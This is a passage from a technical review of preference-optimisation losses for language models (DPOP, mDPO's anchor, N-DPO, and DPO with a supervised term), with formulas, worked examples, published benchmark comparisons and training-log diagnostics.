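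Each score comes from a single random seed, and neither set of experiments varies the number of pairs or the choice of baseline. The results therefore show that adding the term can help, but they do not test the theory's more specific predictions that the term's weight should fall as the data grow and that other well-covered baselines should also work.

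## Penalties tied to the reference model's probability

A supervised loss keeps raising the chosen response's probability, however likely that response already is. The strength of other terms depends on how current probabilities compare with those under the reference model. The best known is DPO-Positive (DPOP), which acts only while the chosen response is less likely than it was at the start of training. A smoother version, from work on models that handle images, fades gradually as the chosen response becomes more likely. A term proposed in 2026 is instead meant to keep the combined probability of both responses near its starting level.

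### DPOP's formula

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues introduced DPOP in 2024 in *Smaug*. Let $u$ be the change in the chosen response's log-probability relative to the reference model, and $v$ the same change for the rejected response. In the form that Cho and colleagues give, the loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[u - v - \lambda \max(0, -u)\right]\right).$$

When $u$ is positive, the penalty is zero and the loss equals DPO's. When $u$ is negative, the expression in square brackets becomes $(1+\lambda)u - v$, so each unit of log-probability that the chosen response loses counts $1+\lambda$ times. The loss then drops below its starting value only if the rejected response's log-probability falls by more than $1+\lambda$ times as much as the chosen response's.

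The DPOP penalty distinguishes the two training runs from the first section, which both had a DPO loss of 0.05. In the run where the chosen response rose by 15 and the rejected one fell by 15, the DPOP loss is still 0.05. In the run where the chosen response fell by 20 and the rejected one by 50, a λ of 5 raises the loss to 7.0, ten times its starting value. The rejected response would have to fall by 120, instead of 50, to bring the loss back to that starting value.

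Differentiating the loss gives a rejected weight of $\beta c'$, where $c'$ is the usual sigmoid factor computed from the penalised margin. Below the reference level, the chosen weight is $(1+\lambda)\beta c'$. The ratio of chosen to rejected weight is therefore $1+\lambda$ below the reference level and 1 above it. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) reports that Pal and colleagues used λ from 5 to 500, so the ratio below the reference level ranges from 6 to 501. Cho and colleagues used λ = 5 in their runs, following the original setting.

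As with the supervised weight α, the same value of λ can give different losses. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* lists DPOP in a form where β does not multiply the penalty. The ratio is then $1+\lambda/\beta$, so a λ of 5 with a β of 0.1 gives 51 instead of 6. The abbreviation is ambiguous too, because *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses it for a different method, which penalises a response generated by the reference model.

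Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness*, liken the penalty to an extra supervised loss that depends on how far the chosen response has moved from the reference model. The comparison is apt, but a supervised loss is added outside the sigmoid and doesn't change the weight on the rejected response, whereas DPOP's penalty is inside the sigmoid and changes both weights. For example, if the chosen response has lost 1 unit of log-probability relative to the reference model and the rejected one has lost 30, with β at 0.1, plain DPO's sigmoid factor is 0.05, so the pair produces only a small update. With a λ of 50, DPOP's penalty makes the margin negative and raises the factor to 0.89. DPOP then pushes the chosen response up about 870 times as hard as DPO would, and the rejected one down 17 times as hard.

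### What a large λ does near the switching point

Training starts with the model equal to the reference model, the point where the penalty switches on or off. The worked example from the second section, in which plain DPO makes the chosen response less likely, shows what happens at that point. The changes below are again in units of the step size.

| Position of the chosen response | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
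|---|---|---|---|
| Above the reference level, any λ | −1 | −5.25 | +4.25 |
| Just below it, λ = 5 | +24 | +24.75 | −0.75 |
| Just below it, λ = 50 | +249 | +294.75 | −45.75 |
| Just below it, λ = 500 | +2,499 | +2,994.75 | −495.75 |

Ordinary DPO steps lower the chosen response's log-probability until it drops below the reference model's, and a corrective step then raises it again. With a λ of 5, one corrective step offsets 24 ordinary steps. Over those 25 steps, the chosen response's log-probability has no net change, while the rejected response's falls by an average of 4.05 per step. A supervised term with a weight ratio of 1.2, the smallest that stops this chosen response's log-probability from falling, gives the same average result.

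The average movement is the same whether λ is 50, with one correction every 250 steps, or 500, with one every 2,500. As long as steps are small, λ affects the size and frequency of the corrections much more than the overall direction of training. The penalty's average weight also adapts to each pair, unlike a fixed α. If DPO alone would raise a chosen response, the penalty never becomes active, and otherwise it is active just often enough to hold that response near its starting level.

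Real training differs from this picture in ways that make a very large λ risky. Developers often go through a preference dataset only once or a few times, so the steps taken on each pair have few chances to average out. A correction 2,500 times as large as an ordinary step can carry the model far past the reference level, where the first-order estimates no longer hold. A pair below that level can also dominate its batch. If the training code caps the length of the combined gradient, as is common, one large correction shrinks every other pair's contribution to that step.

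The penalty also depends only on the log-probability of the whole response. In the earlier example of two responses with a shared ending, the tokens of the ending could therefore lose probability even if the penalty kept the chosen response's total log-probability steady.

### Pairs that differ by a few words

Pal and colleagues developed DPOP after finding that DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses in datasets where the paired responses had a small edit distance. As in the earlier example, this can happen when both responses share an ending that is easier to predict after the chosen word than after the rejected one. For instance, "which lies on the Seine" is more predictable after "Paris" than after "Lyon".

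The one-token theorem in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* rests on the same assumption. In its simplified model, a DPO step lowers the probability of the later tokens in the chosen response, or at best leaves it unchanged, so the response's total probability falls further when it shares a longer ending with the rejected response.

The GPT-2 sentiment runs in the same paper followed this pattern. The probability of the chosen answer rose only when the answer was a single word. It fell when the two answers shared an ending, and fell further with the longer ending.

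These runs show the problem that DPOP addresses, but they do not test DPOP. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025) offer some support for it in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*. They used DPOP in preference training for a Polish language model with 11 billion parameters and say that it does better than DPO on pairs with a small edit distance, though they give no figures for this comparison.

### The loss can still reach its minimum the wrong way

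Cho and colleagues object that DPOP keeps DPO's basic flaw. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, $v$ falls without limit and the loss approaches zero for any fixed, nonzero probability of the chosen response. The penalty increases the loss when the chosen response becomes less likely, but a large enough fall in the rejected response's probability can always offset that increase.

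In the three-response example from the first section, the DPOP penalty does not affect the bad solution, which puts half the probability on the preferred response a and half on the worst response c. The penalty is zero because the probability of a has risen from 0.45 to 0.5.

Cho and colleagues also argue that the penalty becomes substantial only when the chosen response's probability approaches zero. How far the probability must fall before the penalty matters depends on λ. In their illustration, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4. If that drops to 0.1, plain DPO's loss returns to its starting value once the rejected response has also become four times less likely. With the penalty and a λ of 5, the rejected response must become 4,096 times less likely. That is a fall of 8.3 in log-probability, which is severe for a one-word answer but routine for a long response.

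To see what each loss does in practice, they trained a small, randomly initialised network on four prompts with four possible responses each. Each prompt had one preference pair, so two of its responses appeared in no pair. DPOP stopped the chosen responses from losing probability but did not raise their probability meaningfully, and on one prompt the chosen response ended with almost exactly the probability the reference model gave it. The probability of the rejected responses fell to zero, and on some prompts the responses outside the pair gained probability. This is what the switching behaviour predicts for pairs that DPO would displace.

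DPOP did not move towards the bad minimum in two language-model experiments. When Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, DPO lowered both the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, whereas DPOP raised the chosen one and lowered the rejected one. DPOP also raised the chosen log-probability in the TL;DR runs described earlier.

The penalty stops pushing a response up once it is above its reference level, so a sustained rise needs explaining. Corrections may overshoot, and a correction to one pair can also raise similar chosen responses in other pairs, which is more likely with real text than with four small, separate choices. As the gradients of the two responses change, the ordinary DPO push may also become enough to raise the chosen response without the penalty. A rise in the chosen response's probability is still limited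 evidence against the objection, which also concerns text outside the pair.

### A smooth anchor on the chosen reward

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, use a separate loss on the chosen response's implicit reward:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\left(\hat r(y_w) - \delta\right)$$

By default δ is zero, so the anchor compares the chosen response's probability with the reference model's, as DPOP does. The anchor adds $\beta\,\sigma(\delta - \hat r(y_w))$ to the chosen weight and nothing to the rejected weight. This addition is β/2 at the start of training. It approaches β if the chosen response becomes much less likely and zero if it becomes much more likely. When the anchor is added to DPO, the chosen weight therefore starts at twice the rejected weight, whatever the value of β.

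The next table compares the total chosen weight under four losses when β is 0.1 and the rejected response has already lost 30 units of log-probability. The supervised loss is averaged over 200 tokens and has an α of 1, and DPOP has a λ of 5.

| Change in the chosen log-probability | DPO | DPO with supervised loss | DPOP | DPO with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.600 | 0.115 |
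| −1 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| +1 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.052 |
| +20 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.013 |

DPOP's chosen weight drops more than tenfold as the response crosses the reference level, while the anchor's barely changes there. The anchor's push fades, but DPO's fades faster because the margin is also growing. In the last row, the chosen weight is about 19 times the rejected weight, so training on a well-separated pair comes to resemble a weak form of supervised fine-tuning. Because the anchor's push never disappears, it also removes the bad solution in the three-response example, and the combined loss is lowest when response a has all the probability.

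This anchor is part of mDPO, a method for models that answer questions about images. Wang and colleagues had found that DPO worked about as well on such a model when they removed every image from the preference data, which suggested that the model was learning preferences about text alone. They therefore added a second preference loss, which keeps the response fixed and compares the original image with a badly cropped one. The full method combines ordinary DPO, this image loss and the anchor.

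They tested each part on Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, using 10,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 scored answers on the MMHalBench benchmark from 0 to 6. The last column gives the percentage of responses on another benchmark, Object HalBench, that mentioned objects absent from the image.

| Training | MMHalBench score | Responses with invented objects |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% |
| DPO with the anchor | 2.36 | 40.3% |
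| DPO with the image loss | 2.50 | 34.3% |
| All three (mDPO) | 2.96 | 27.0% |

Adding the anchor to plain DPO made little difference. The four-point drop in invented objects, measured on 300 examples, is about one standard error. With the image loss, the anchor's gain was larger, at 0.46 on the first benchmark and 7.3 points on the second, possibly because the image loss also depends only on a difference. The model can lower this loss while making the chosen response less likely with the correct image, as long as the response becomes even less likely with the cropped one. The anchor would then counteract two sources of displacement, but the ablation measures only the quality of the answers, so it cannot confirm this.

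Wang and colleagues also tried anchors that push the rewards of rejected combinations below zero. With one added for the rejected response, the model scored 2.98 and invented objects in 29.3% of responses, essentially the same as with the chosen anchor alone. With another added for the cropped image, it scored 2.85 and invented objects in 34.7%. DPO and the image loss already push these rewards down relative to the chosen one, so the extra anchors were probably largely redundant.

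### Preserving the pair's total probability

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* aims to leave responses outside the pair alone. If the total probability of the chosen and rejected responses stays constant, so does the total probability of all other responses. Any probability the rejected response loses must then go to the chosen one. The paper contrasts this with supervised losses and DPOP, which it says raise the chosen response's likelihood unconditionally. That is true of supervised losses, but DPOP's penalty stops applying once the chosen response reaches its probability under the reference model.

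The probability of a long response is extremely small and sensitive to length, so the method replaces it with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, the same quantity that ORPO uses. Let $P_\theta$ be the sum of the two geometric means under the current model and $P_{\text{ref}}$ their sum under the reference model. The penalty is

$$R = \lambda\left(\log \frac{P_\theta}{P_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2.$$

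Adding this penalty to a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens gives N-DPO. When the total has fallen, the penalty pushes the probabilities of both responses up, which increases the weight on the chosen response and reduces the weight on the rejected one. When the total has risen, it pushes both probabilities down. None of the other terms discussed so far pushes the chosen response's probability down. At the start of training the total has not changed, so the penalty has no effect.

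In the three-response example, a and b start with a combined probability of 0.9. The N-DPO loss is lowest when a has probability 0.9, b has 0 and c keeps its 0.1. This is the intended behaviour, and it is more conservative than the solution under the supervised loss or the anchor, which also reduces c to 0.

The argument is weaker for long responses, because the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities is not the probability of the response. If the geometric mean of a 200-token response drops from 0.50 to 0.48, the response becomes about 3,500 times less likely. The sum of the two geometric means can therefore stay the same while the two responses' total probability changes by a large factor, so keeping that sum constant does not keep the probability of all other responses constant.

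The penalty is also weak at the settings the researchers chose, which for Llama 3.1 8B were β = 3 and λ = 0.025. Suppose both responses have 200 tokens and a geometric mean token probability of 0.5, which then falls to 0.48 for the chosen response and 0.16 for the rejected one. The reward margin is then 3.3, close to the average the paper reports for these settings, and the weight ratio is only 1.22. For the two means to sum to 1 again, the chosen response's mean would have to rise to 0.84, and a penalty this weak may not raise it that far.

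The researchers trained three models on UltraFeedback and compared N-DPO with DPO, DPOP, and DPO plus a supervised loss. The first three rows below give length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. The other rows give the average change from the reference model, in percentage points, on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model and measure | Reference | DPO | N-DPO | DPOP | DPO with supervised loss |
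|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, win rate | 18.2% | 23.7% | 25.5% | 18.2% | 20.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, win rate | 18.8% | 21.7% | 25.0% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| OLMo 7B, win rate | 4.5% | 9.0% | 9.9% | 4.4% | 2.7% |
| Mistral 7B, other tests | – | −2.8 | −1.0 | +0.8 | +3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, other tests | – | −3.3 | +3.0 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 7B, other tests | – | −1.6 | +0.7 | +1.3 | −4.9 |

N-DPO had the highest win rate with all three models, and on the other tests it either lost less than DPO or gained. DPOP made small gains on those tests but did not improve on the reference models' win rates. A λ large enough to keep the models close to where they started could explain this, but the paper does not list the values of λ for DPOP or of α for the supervised loss. The supervised loss's very low Llama score should also be treated with caution, because the paper gives two different scores for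 that method, 76.4% and 93.5%, on the first version of AlpacaEval, which the researchers used to choose settings.

Besides adding a penalty, N-DPO averages over tokens and used roughly three times DPO's learning rate. A separate comparison isolates the penalty better by setting λ to zero. In that comparison, the penalty raised the win rate by 1.9 points for Mistral, 0.9 for Llama and 0.7 for OLMo. N-DPO's own scores differ between the two comparisons, with Llama at 25.0% in one and 29.4% in the other, so only differences within each comparison are informative. These differences suggest that the penalty has a modest benefit, but they do not show how much of N-DPO's advantage over DPO comes from the other changes.

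Applying the same penalty to SimPO gave mixed results. The win rate rose from 5.2% to 8.7% for OLMo but fell slightly for the other two models. On the other tests, Llama gained 2.6 points compared with plain SimPO and OLMo lost 4.1.

The effect on likelihoods also varied between models. The stable chosen likelihoods mentioned earlier were for Llama, where N-DPO also greatly reduced the sharp drops on outlier tokens. The paper attributes this to the penalty's gradient, which is largest for unlikely tokens. The same is true of a supervised loss or DPOP, since all of them act through the gradients of token log-probabilities. For OLMo, the average log-probability change improved from −5.9 to −4.5 among outlier tokens but worsened from −0.16 to −0.38 across all tokens. For Mistral, it worsened from −4.1 to −6.0 among outliers and from −0.30 to −0.48 overall. The higher learning rate may explain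 why these models moved further from the reference despite the penalty.

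## What happens when the supervised loss is too strong

Unlike the penalties in the previous section, a supervised loss with a fixed weight does not weaken or switch off as the chosen response becomes more likely. It can therefore have a mild effect at the start of training but outweigh the preference loss by the end. The model then mainly learns to reproduce the dataset's chosen answers. The harm depends largely on the quality of those answers and on how long training lasts.

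### Why a fixed weight gains influence

In a DPO step with a supervised term, the chosen weight is $\beta c + \alpha$, where α is the effective weight and $c$ is the sigmoid factor. If $m$ is the reward margin, then $1/c = 1 + e^m$, so the supervised part relative to the DPO part is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta c} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\left(1 + e^{m}\right).$$

This grows exponentially. Once the reward margin passes 2, each further unit multiplies it by at least 2.5.

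In the worked example from the second section, an effective weight of 0.02 made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely at the start of training. The table shows what happens to the same pair as its reward margin grows, with the gradients held fixed. Changes are in units of the step size.

| Reward margin | Weight ratio | Chosen | Rejected | Log-probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
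| 0 | 1.4 | +1.0 | −2.9 | +3.9 |
| 1.2 | 1.9 | +1.5 | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| 2.0 | 2.7 | +1.8 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| 3.0 | 5.2 | +1.9 | +1.9 | 0.0 |
| 4.0 | 12.1 | +2.0 | +2.2 | −0.2 |

The probability of the rejected response stops falling at a reward margin of about 1.2. At about 3.0 the margin stops growing, while the probabilities of both responses continue to rise. If training on other pairs pushes the margin above 3.0, this pair's own updates bring it back down. Plain DPO updates would keep widening the margin. Halving the supervised weight raises the limit only from 3.0 to 3.7.

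The ceiling exists only for pairs whose chosen response plain DPO would make less likely.

Real gradients change during training, which limits what the example can predict. As the chosen response becomes more likely, its gradient usually shrinks. If it shrank to half its length without changing direction, the ratios that move both responses the right way would run from 2.4 to 3.75, instead of from 1.2 to 1.9. Some growth in the ratio would then help. The two gradients can also become less aligned as the model learns to distinguish the responses, and then raising the probability of one response no longer raises that of the other.

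The fixed weight also shifts more of the upward push in a batch from hard pairs to easy ones. Suppose one pair still has a reward margin of 0 and nine others have reached 4. The DPO parts of the weights on their chosen responses add up to 0.066, and three quarters of that comes from the hard pair. The supervised parts add up to 0.2, and nine tenths of that comes from the easy pairs. Most of the upward push therefore comes from pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

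### A pull towards the dataset

The supervised term pulls the model towards the distribution of chosen responses, as in the derivation of CPO. The term does not include the reference model, although it is sometimes described as a way to keep the model close to its starting point.

Most preference datasets contain only one or a few chosen responses per prompt. With a single pair, the combined loss is lowest when the model gives the chosen response all the probability, however many other good answers exist. The reinforcement-learning objective that DPO replaced has a less extreme solution. In the three-response example from the first section, with β set to 1, that solution gives the best response 59% of the probability, the second-best 36% and the worst 5%.

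Training on many prompts for a short time does not usually reach the single-answer solution, because the model also learns what the chosen answers have in common. A result on maths problems suggests that a lightly weighted supervised term can leave plenty of variety. Pang and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each GSM8K problem and took the most common final answer, which would have changed nothing if the trained model had given the same solution every time. Voting raised the starting model's accuracy from 55.6% to 70.7%, removing 34% of its errors. After four rounds of training, it raised accuracy from 81.6% to 88.7%, removing 39% of the errors.

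Their result does not show whether plain DPO would have left more variety. It also concerns only the lighter, averaged form of the term.

### What the loss contours show

Cho and colleagues argue that DPO with a supervised loss is hard to tune, because a small weight does not fix DPO's problem and a large one makes the supervised loss dominate training. Their tenfold estimate, given earlier, applies to a loss summed over tokens. With the same settings but a loss averaged over 200 tokens, the supervised part does not reach ten times the DPO part until the reward margin is about 5.3.

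To illustrate the tuning problem, they mapped the loss for a pair to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.4 (chosen) and 0.1 (rejected). With α at 0.01 or 0.1, the map looked much like plain DPO's, in which lowering the rejected probability to almost zero is enough to make the loss small. With α at 1, the loss also favoured a higher chosen probability, as they intended. With α at 10, the contours became extreme, which led them to conclude that training would move the model far from the reference.

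A calculation with β at 0.1 shows why the maps change. Cutting the rejected probability a hundredfold lowers the loss by 0.20 for any α. Doubling the chosen probability from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.10 when α is 0.1, by 0.73 when α is 1 and by 7.0 when α is 10.

The maps are less useful for choosing α in practice. Their axes are whole-response probabilities, and for a 200-token answer both are practically zero throughout training. The minimum is also in the same place for every positive α, where the chosen response has probability 1 and the rejected one has probability 0. Cho and colleagues prove that their alternative, Bounded-DPO (BDPO), which limits the influence of the rejected response, has this minimum too. The supervised loss differs in how large its gradient remains once a pair is well separated.

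### One hundred passes through a small dataset

The 100-epoch run described in the previous section also included DPO with a supervised loss. Its 1% sample of UltraFeedback contained roughly 640 pairs, and the learning rate was at least 50 times higher than in the researchers' main experiments. They set α to 1 and β to 0.1.

With the supervised loss, the probabilities of the chosen responses approached 100% and those of the rejected responses approached zero. The model had largely memorised its training data. The researchers also measured each model's KL divergence from the reference model and asked each model to solve $X^2 + 3 = 12$.

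| Training | KL divergence from the reference | Answer to the equation |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 372 | repeats the same line |
| DPO with supervised loss | 347 | a long, repetitive string of false fractions |
| DPOP | 240 | a fluent solution with the wrong result, 0.8 |
| BDPO | 177 | 3 or −3, with a slip in the working |

With the supervised loss, the model reached a divergence of 347 from the reference, slightly less than with plain DPO. Cho and colleagues present the 347 as evidence that the loss moves the model away from the reference, but the comparison shows only that the loss did not restrain the model. The sample answers come from a single prompt, so they illustrate the damage but don't measure how common it was.

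The rejected responses also behaved differently from those in the fixed-gradient example, where a dominant supervised term eventually makes them more likely. With so few pairs and so many passes, the model could learn each pair separately, and the two gradients probably became much less aligned. Developers usually train on each preference pair one to three times, so this run is best treated as a stress test.

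### Benchmark scores after ordinary training

In the main experiments, which used more typical settings, Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the chosen responses and then applied each preference method. For instruction following, they trained the models on UltraFeedback for up to three epochs and tested them on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. For mathematics, they trained the smaller model for one epoch on 220,000 pairs from UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset, and tested it on GSM8K with four worked examples in the prompt.

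| Training | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Each IFEval score is the average of four accuracy measures. With the smaller model, supervised fine-tuning alone scored 23.03, and every preference method scored higher.

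The supervised loss scored slightly higher than plain DPO on IFEval at both sizes and slightly lower on GSM8K. None of these differences is large enough to matter. The GSM8K gap of 0.54 points is seven of the 1,319 test problems, and the standard error of a single score is about 1.2 points on GSM8K and between 1.5 and 2 points on IFEval.

BDPO came first in all three columns, but Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once, reported the best combination of learning rate and epoch count for each method, and did not tune α. The scores therefore don't support the idea that a supervised weight of 1 ruins a model in ordinary training, nor do they show a large benefit from it.

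### Two different results on mathematics

Pang and colleagues found that the same kind of term improved GSM8K accuracy by 11.3 points over plain DPO. The small drop in the newer experiment could be due to chance, but the absence of a similarly large gain still needs an explanation.

Prior fine-tuning on the chosen answers is an unlikely explanation, because it made no difference to the combined loss in the older experiment. The other differences are harder to rule out:

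| | Pang and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-70B-chat | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
| Training answers | nearly all written by the model itself | from an existing dataset |
| Training problems | from GSM8K | from UltraInteract |
| Supervised loss | averaged over tokens | summed in the formula, unstated for the runs |
| Choice of α | best of four values | fixed at 1 |

The source of the answers probably matters. When a model writes its own training solutions, the supervised loss reinforces correct reasoning it can already produce. If the answers come from elsewhere, the model also has to learn unfamiliar wording and methods.

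Yan, Miao and colleagues tested how the source of the answers affects plain DPO in *3D-Properties* (2024). They trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems and measured the share of test solutions that GPT-4 gave full marks. The 13-billion-parameter model gained 4.9 points over its starting score when both answers in each pair came from the model being trained, but lost 5.4 when both came from elsewhere. The 33-billion-parameter model gained 3.0 and 2.1 points respectively. Outside answers thus hurt the smaller model more, and Cho and colleagues used a far smaller one. But these runs had no supervised loss, so they do not show whether its benefit depends on the source in the same way. In the translation experiment described earlier, the supervised loss helped considerably even though many answers came from people or GPT-4.

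Normalisation could matter just as much. If the newer runs summed the loss over tokens, their supervised term was far stronger than in the older experiment. Running the newer experiment with both conventions would separate this explanation from the others, and would take little compute with a model of this size.

### Instruction following favours a small weight

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this more directly by adding the supervised loss to DPO for a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model on UltraFeedback, with weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A weight of 0.03 gave the best result on AlpacaEval 2.0.

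The formula in the paper sums the supervised loss over tokens, but the size of the loss at the start of training implies an average. At that point, with a weight of 0.5, the weighted supervised loss was about equal to the DPO loss. The DPO loss always starts at 0.69, so the unweighted supervised loss must have been about 1.4. That is a normal value per token, whereas the sum over a long response would be in the hundreds.

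With 200-token responses and a β of 0.01, the value in the paper's matching DPO run, the best weight gives a starting ratio of only 1.03 and the largest gives 1.5. The paper treats 0.5 as the upper limit on the grounds that a larger weight would make the supervised loss dominant. However, equal loss values do not mean equal gradients, and under these assumptions the supervised push on the chosen response at that limit is only half of DPO's.

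| Training | Win rate, adjusted for length | Raw win rate | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO with supervised loss, weight 0.03 | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| HyPO, the paper's own method | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

The agreement rate is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher log-probability than the rejected one. HyPO leaves out the reference model's margin on pairs where the reference favours the rejected response. It raised the agreement rate far more than the supervised loss did, which may be because the supervised loss tends to raise the log-probabilities of both responses.

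The gain of 1.8 points is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose the best of five weights on the same benchmark they report. The sweep supports a small weight for this task, but it doesn't show how quickly results deteriorate above that weight, because the researchers don't give scores for the other four.

The same paper compares CPO, which has a much stronger supervised term, with DPO and SimPO. These are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

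| Starting model | DPO | CPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 22.6% | 13.1% | 27.3% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 35.1% | 34.9% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 24.3% | 22.3% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.9% | 38.1% | 46.0% |

CPO scored lower than DPO every time, though only slightly in the second row. Without the length adjustment, CPO looks better, and its win rate with the Mistral instruct model is 39.9%, compared with 31.4% for DPO. The paper tried β values of 0.01 and 0.1, which give starting ratios of 201 and 21 with CPO's original supervised weight of 1. SimPO has no reference model either and did best, so the lack of one cannot be the whole reason for CPO's lower scores. However, SimPO also divides log-probabilities by length, so comparing it with CPO does not isolate the effect of the supervised term.

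Some developers never test weights this small. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes an 8-billion-parameter model for grading other models' answers, reports trying only weights of 0.5 and 1 and choosing 1. Its developers applied the supervised loss only to chosen responses, to avoid making poor responses more likely. But when the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses are similar, training on the chosen response can still make the rejected one more likely.

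### Tasks that need more or less correction

Whether a strong supervised term helps can also depend on the task. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers questions about images. They compared DPO with a simplified version of MPO, the recipe used for InternVL3, which adds a supervised loss summed over tokens. The added loss made results worse in most domains, although training was more stable. They suggest that the loss may cause overfitting on simple examples. This fits the calculation above, where most of the supervised push came from easy pairs.

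Counting was an exception. The original model tended to give a total before counting the objects one by one, which made it less accurate, and imitating good answers helped correct this habit. A supervised loss trains the model directly on the right procedure, whereas a preference loss can correct the habit only if the rejected answers contain it. Yu and colleagues still left the supervised loss out of their final recipe. They used a β of 0.5 because this relatively high value gave the best results.

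They also found that, on preference data collected for other models, fine-tuning on the chosen responses and then running DPO gave a lower final loss and a higher reward accuracy (the share of pairs with a positive reward margin) than adding the supervised loss to DPO. Pang and colleagues found the opposite for GSM8K accuracy. The two findings need not conflict, because a model can rank training pairs well and still write worse answers.

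Reducing the weight on the rejected response has a similar limit. Yan and colleagues kept the coefficient on the chosen response at 0.1 and lowered the one on the rejected response. In their poetry task, results stopped improving consistently once the rejected coefficient fell below 0.08 (a chosen-to-rejected ratio of 1.25). They warn that lowering it too far makes training resemble supervised fine-tuning and harms generalisation.

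A study by Wang and colleagues suggests one possible reason. In that study, the push on the rejected response helped shape the model's final answers to prompts from another dataset only late in training. By then, the push on the chosen response was moving the model away from those answers. A supervised loss with a fixed weight strengthens the push on the chosen response at that stage, when DPO's own push has faded. However, the study's finding comes from plain DPO, and the model's final answers are not necessarily better than its earlier ones.

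A weight that changes during training could avoid the growing imbalance. *Reg-DPO* (2025), a method for video generation, adds a constant to the gradient on the preferred video, which is equivalent to adding a supervised loss. By default, it replaces the constant with a dynamic value, chosen for stability and use across different tasks. For text, multiplying α by each pair's $c$ would keep the weight ratio constant, but that ratio would still suit some pairs better than others.

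### When the chosen answers are weak

A supervised loss is most clearly harmful when the chosen answers are worse than what the model already writes. Such data can still be useful for DPO. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on pairs whose chosen answers came from much smaller models. DPO raised the Tülu model's average score by 2.1 points with chosen answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 11.4 points lower on average. Chosen answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised GSM8K accuracy by 5.5 points, although the Llama model was weaker at GSM8K than the Tülu model.

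DPO can learn from these pairs because it uses the difference between two answers. If the chosen answer is better organised than the rejected one, the model can become better organised without copying the mistakes that both contain. A supervised loss raises the probability of the whole chosen answer, including those mistakes. For these pairs, a fall in the chosen answer's probability might even be desirable. The paper's results are for DPO alone, so they do not show what supervised weight would cancel the gain.

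However, DPO can also train a model to imitate the chosen answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) analyses a setting in which the chosen answers are fixed and the current model writes the rejected ones. In this setting, the DPO gradient is approximately the supervised gradient on the chosen answers plus a term that limits drift from the reference model.

The reason is clearest at the first training step. The gradient of a model's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples, because raising the probability of some responses must lower that of others. Every pair starts with the same sigmoid factor of 0.5, so if the rejected answers are sampled from the model, their gradients cancel on average and leave $\beta/2$ times the supervised gradient on the chosen answers. The quality of the chosen answers therefore limits how good the model can become, and an explicit supervised term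 adds to the preference loss's existing pull towards them.

### Signs in the training log

Training software usually records enough to detect an overly strong term, though each sign has other possible causes.

| Quantity | Warning sign | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected log-probability | rises together with the chosen one | the model is still learning the general format, or plain DPO is raising both |
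| Reward margin | levels off while the chosen log-probability keeps rising | noisy labels, or a learning rate that has fallen close to zero |
| Agreement rate on held-out pairs | stays flat while the supervised loss falls | a reference model that strongly favours many rejected responses |
| Supervised loss | falls on training pairs but rises on held-out ones | too many epochs or too high a learning rate |
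| KL divergence from the reference | keeps growing after benchmark scores have stopped improving | DPO itself, especially with a low β |
| Sampled answers | become repetitive or closely copy the dataset | the squeezing effect, or very little training data |

The first sign that the supervised loss can be too strong appeared when Pang and colleagues used supervised training alone. Reward accuracy is less informative than the reward margin, because accuracy can stay near 100% while the margin stops growing or shrinks.

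Developers can also use the logged rewards to compute the ratio of the supervised push to the DPO push, $\alpha/(\beta c)$. They should use the effective weight for α and calculate $c$ separately for each pair, because calculating it from the average margin can be misleading. If half the pairs have a reward margin of 0 and half have a margin of 6, the average margin of 3 gives a $c$ of 0.05. The true average of $c$ is 0.25, and nearly all of it comes from the pairs that the model has not yet learned. A ratio well above 1 on most pairs means that training has become mostly imitation. To check whether this is harmful, developers can repeat the run with a smaller α and compare the two models' answers.

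## Safety training: the supervised loss compared with filtering the data

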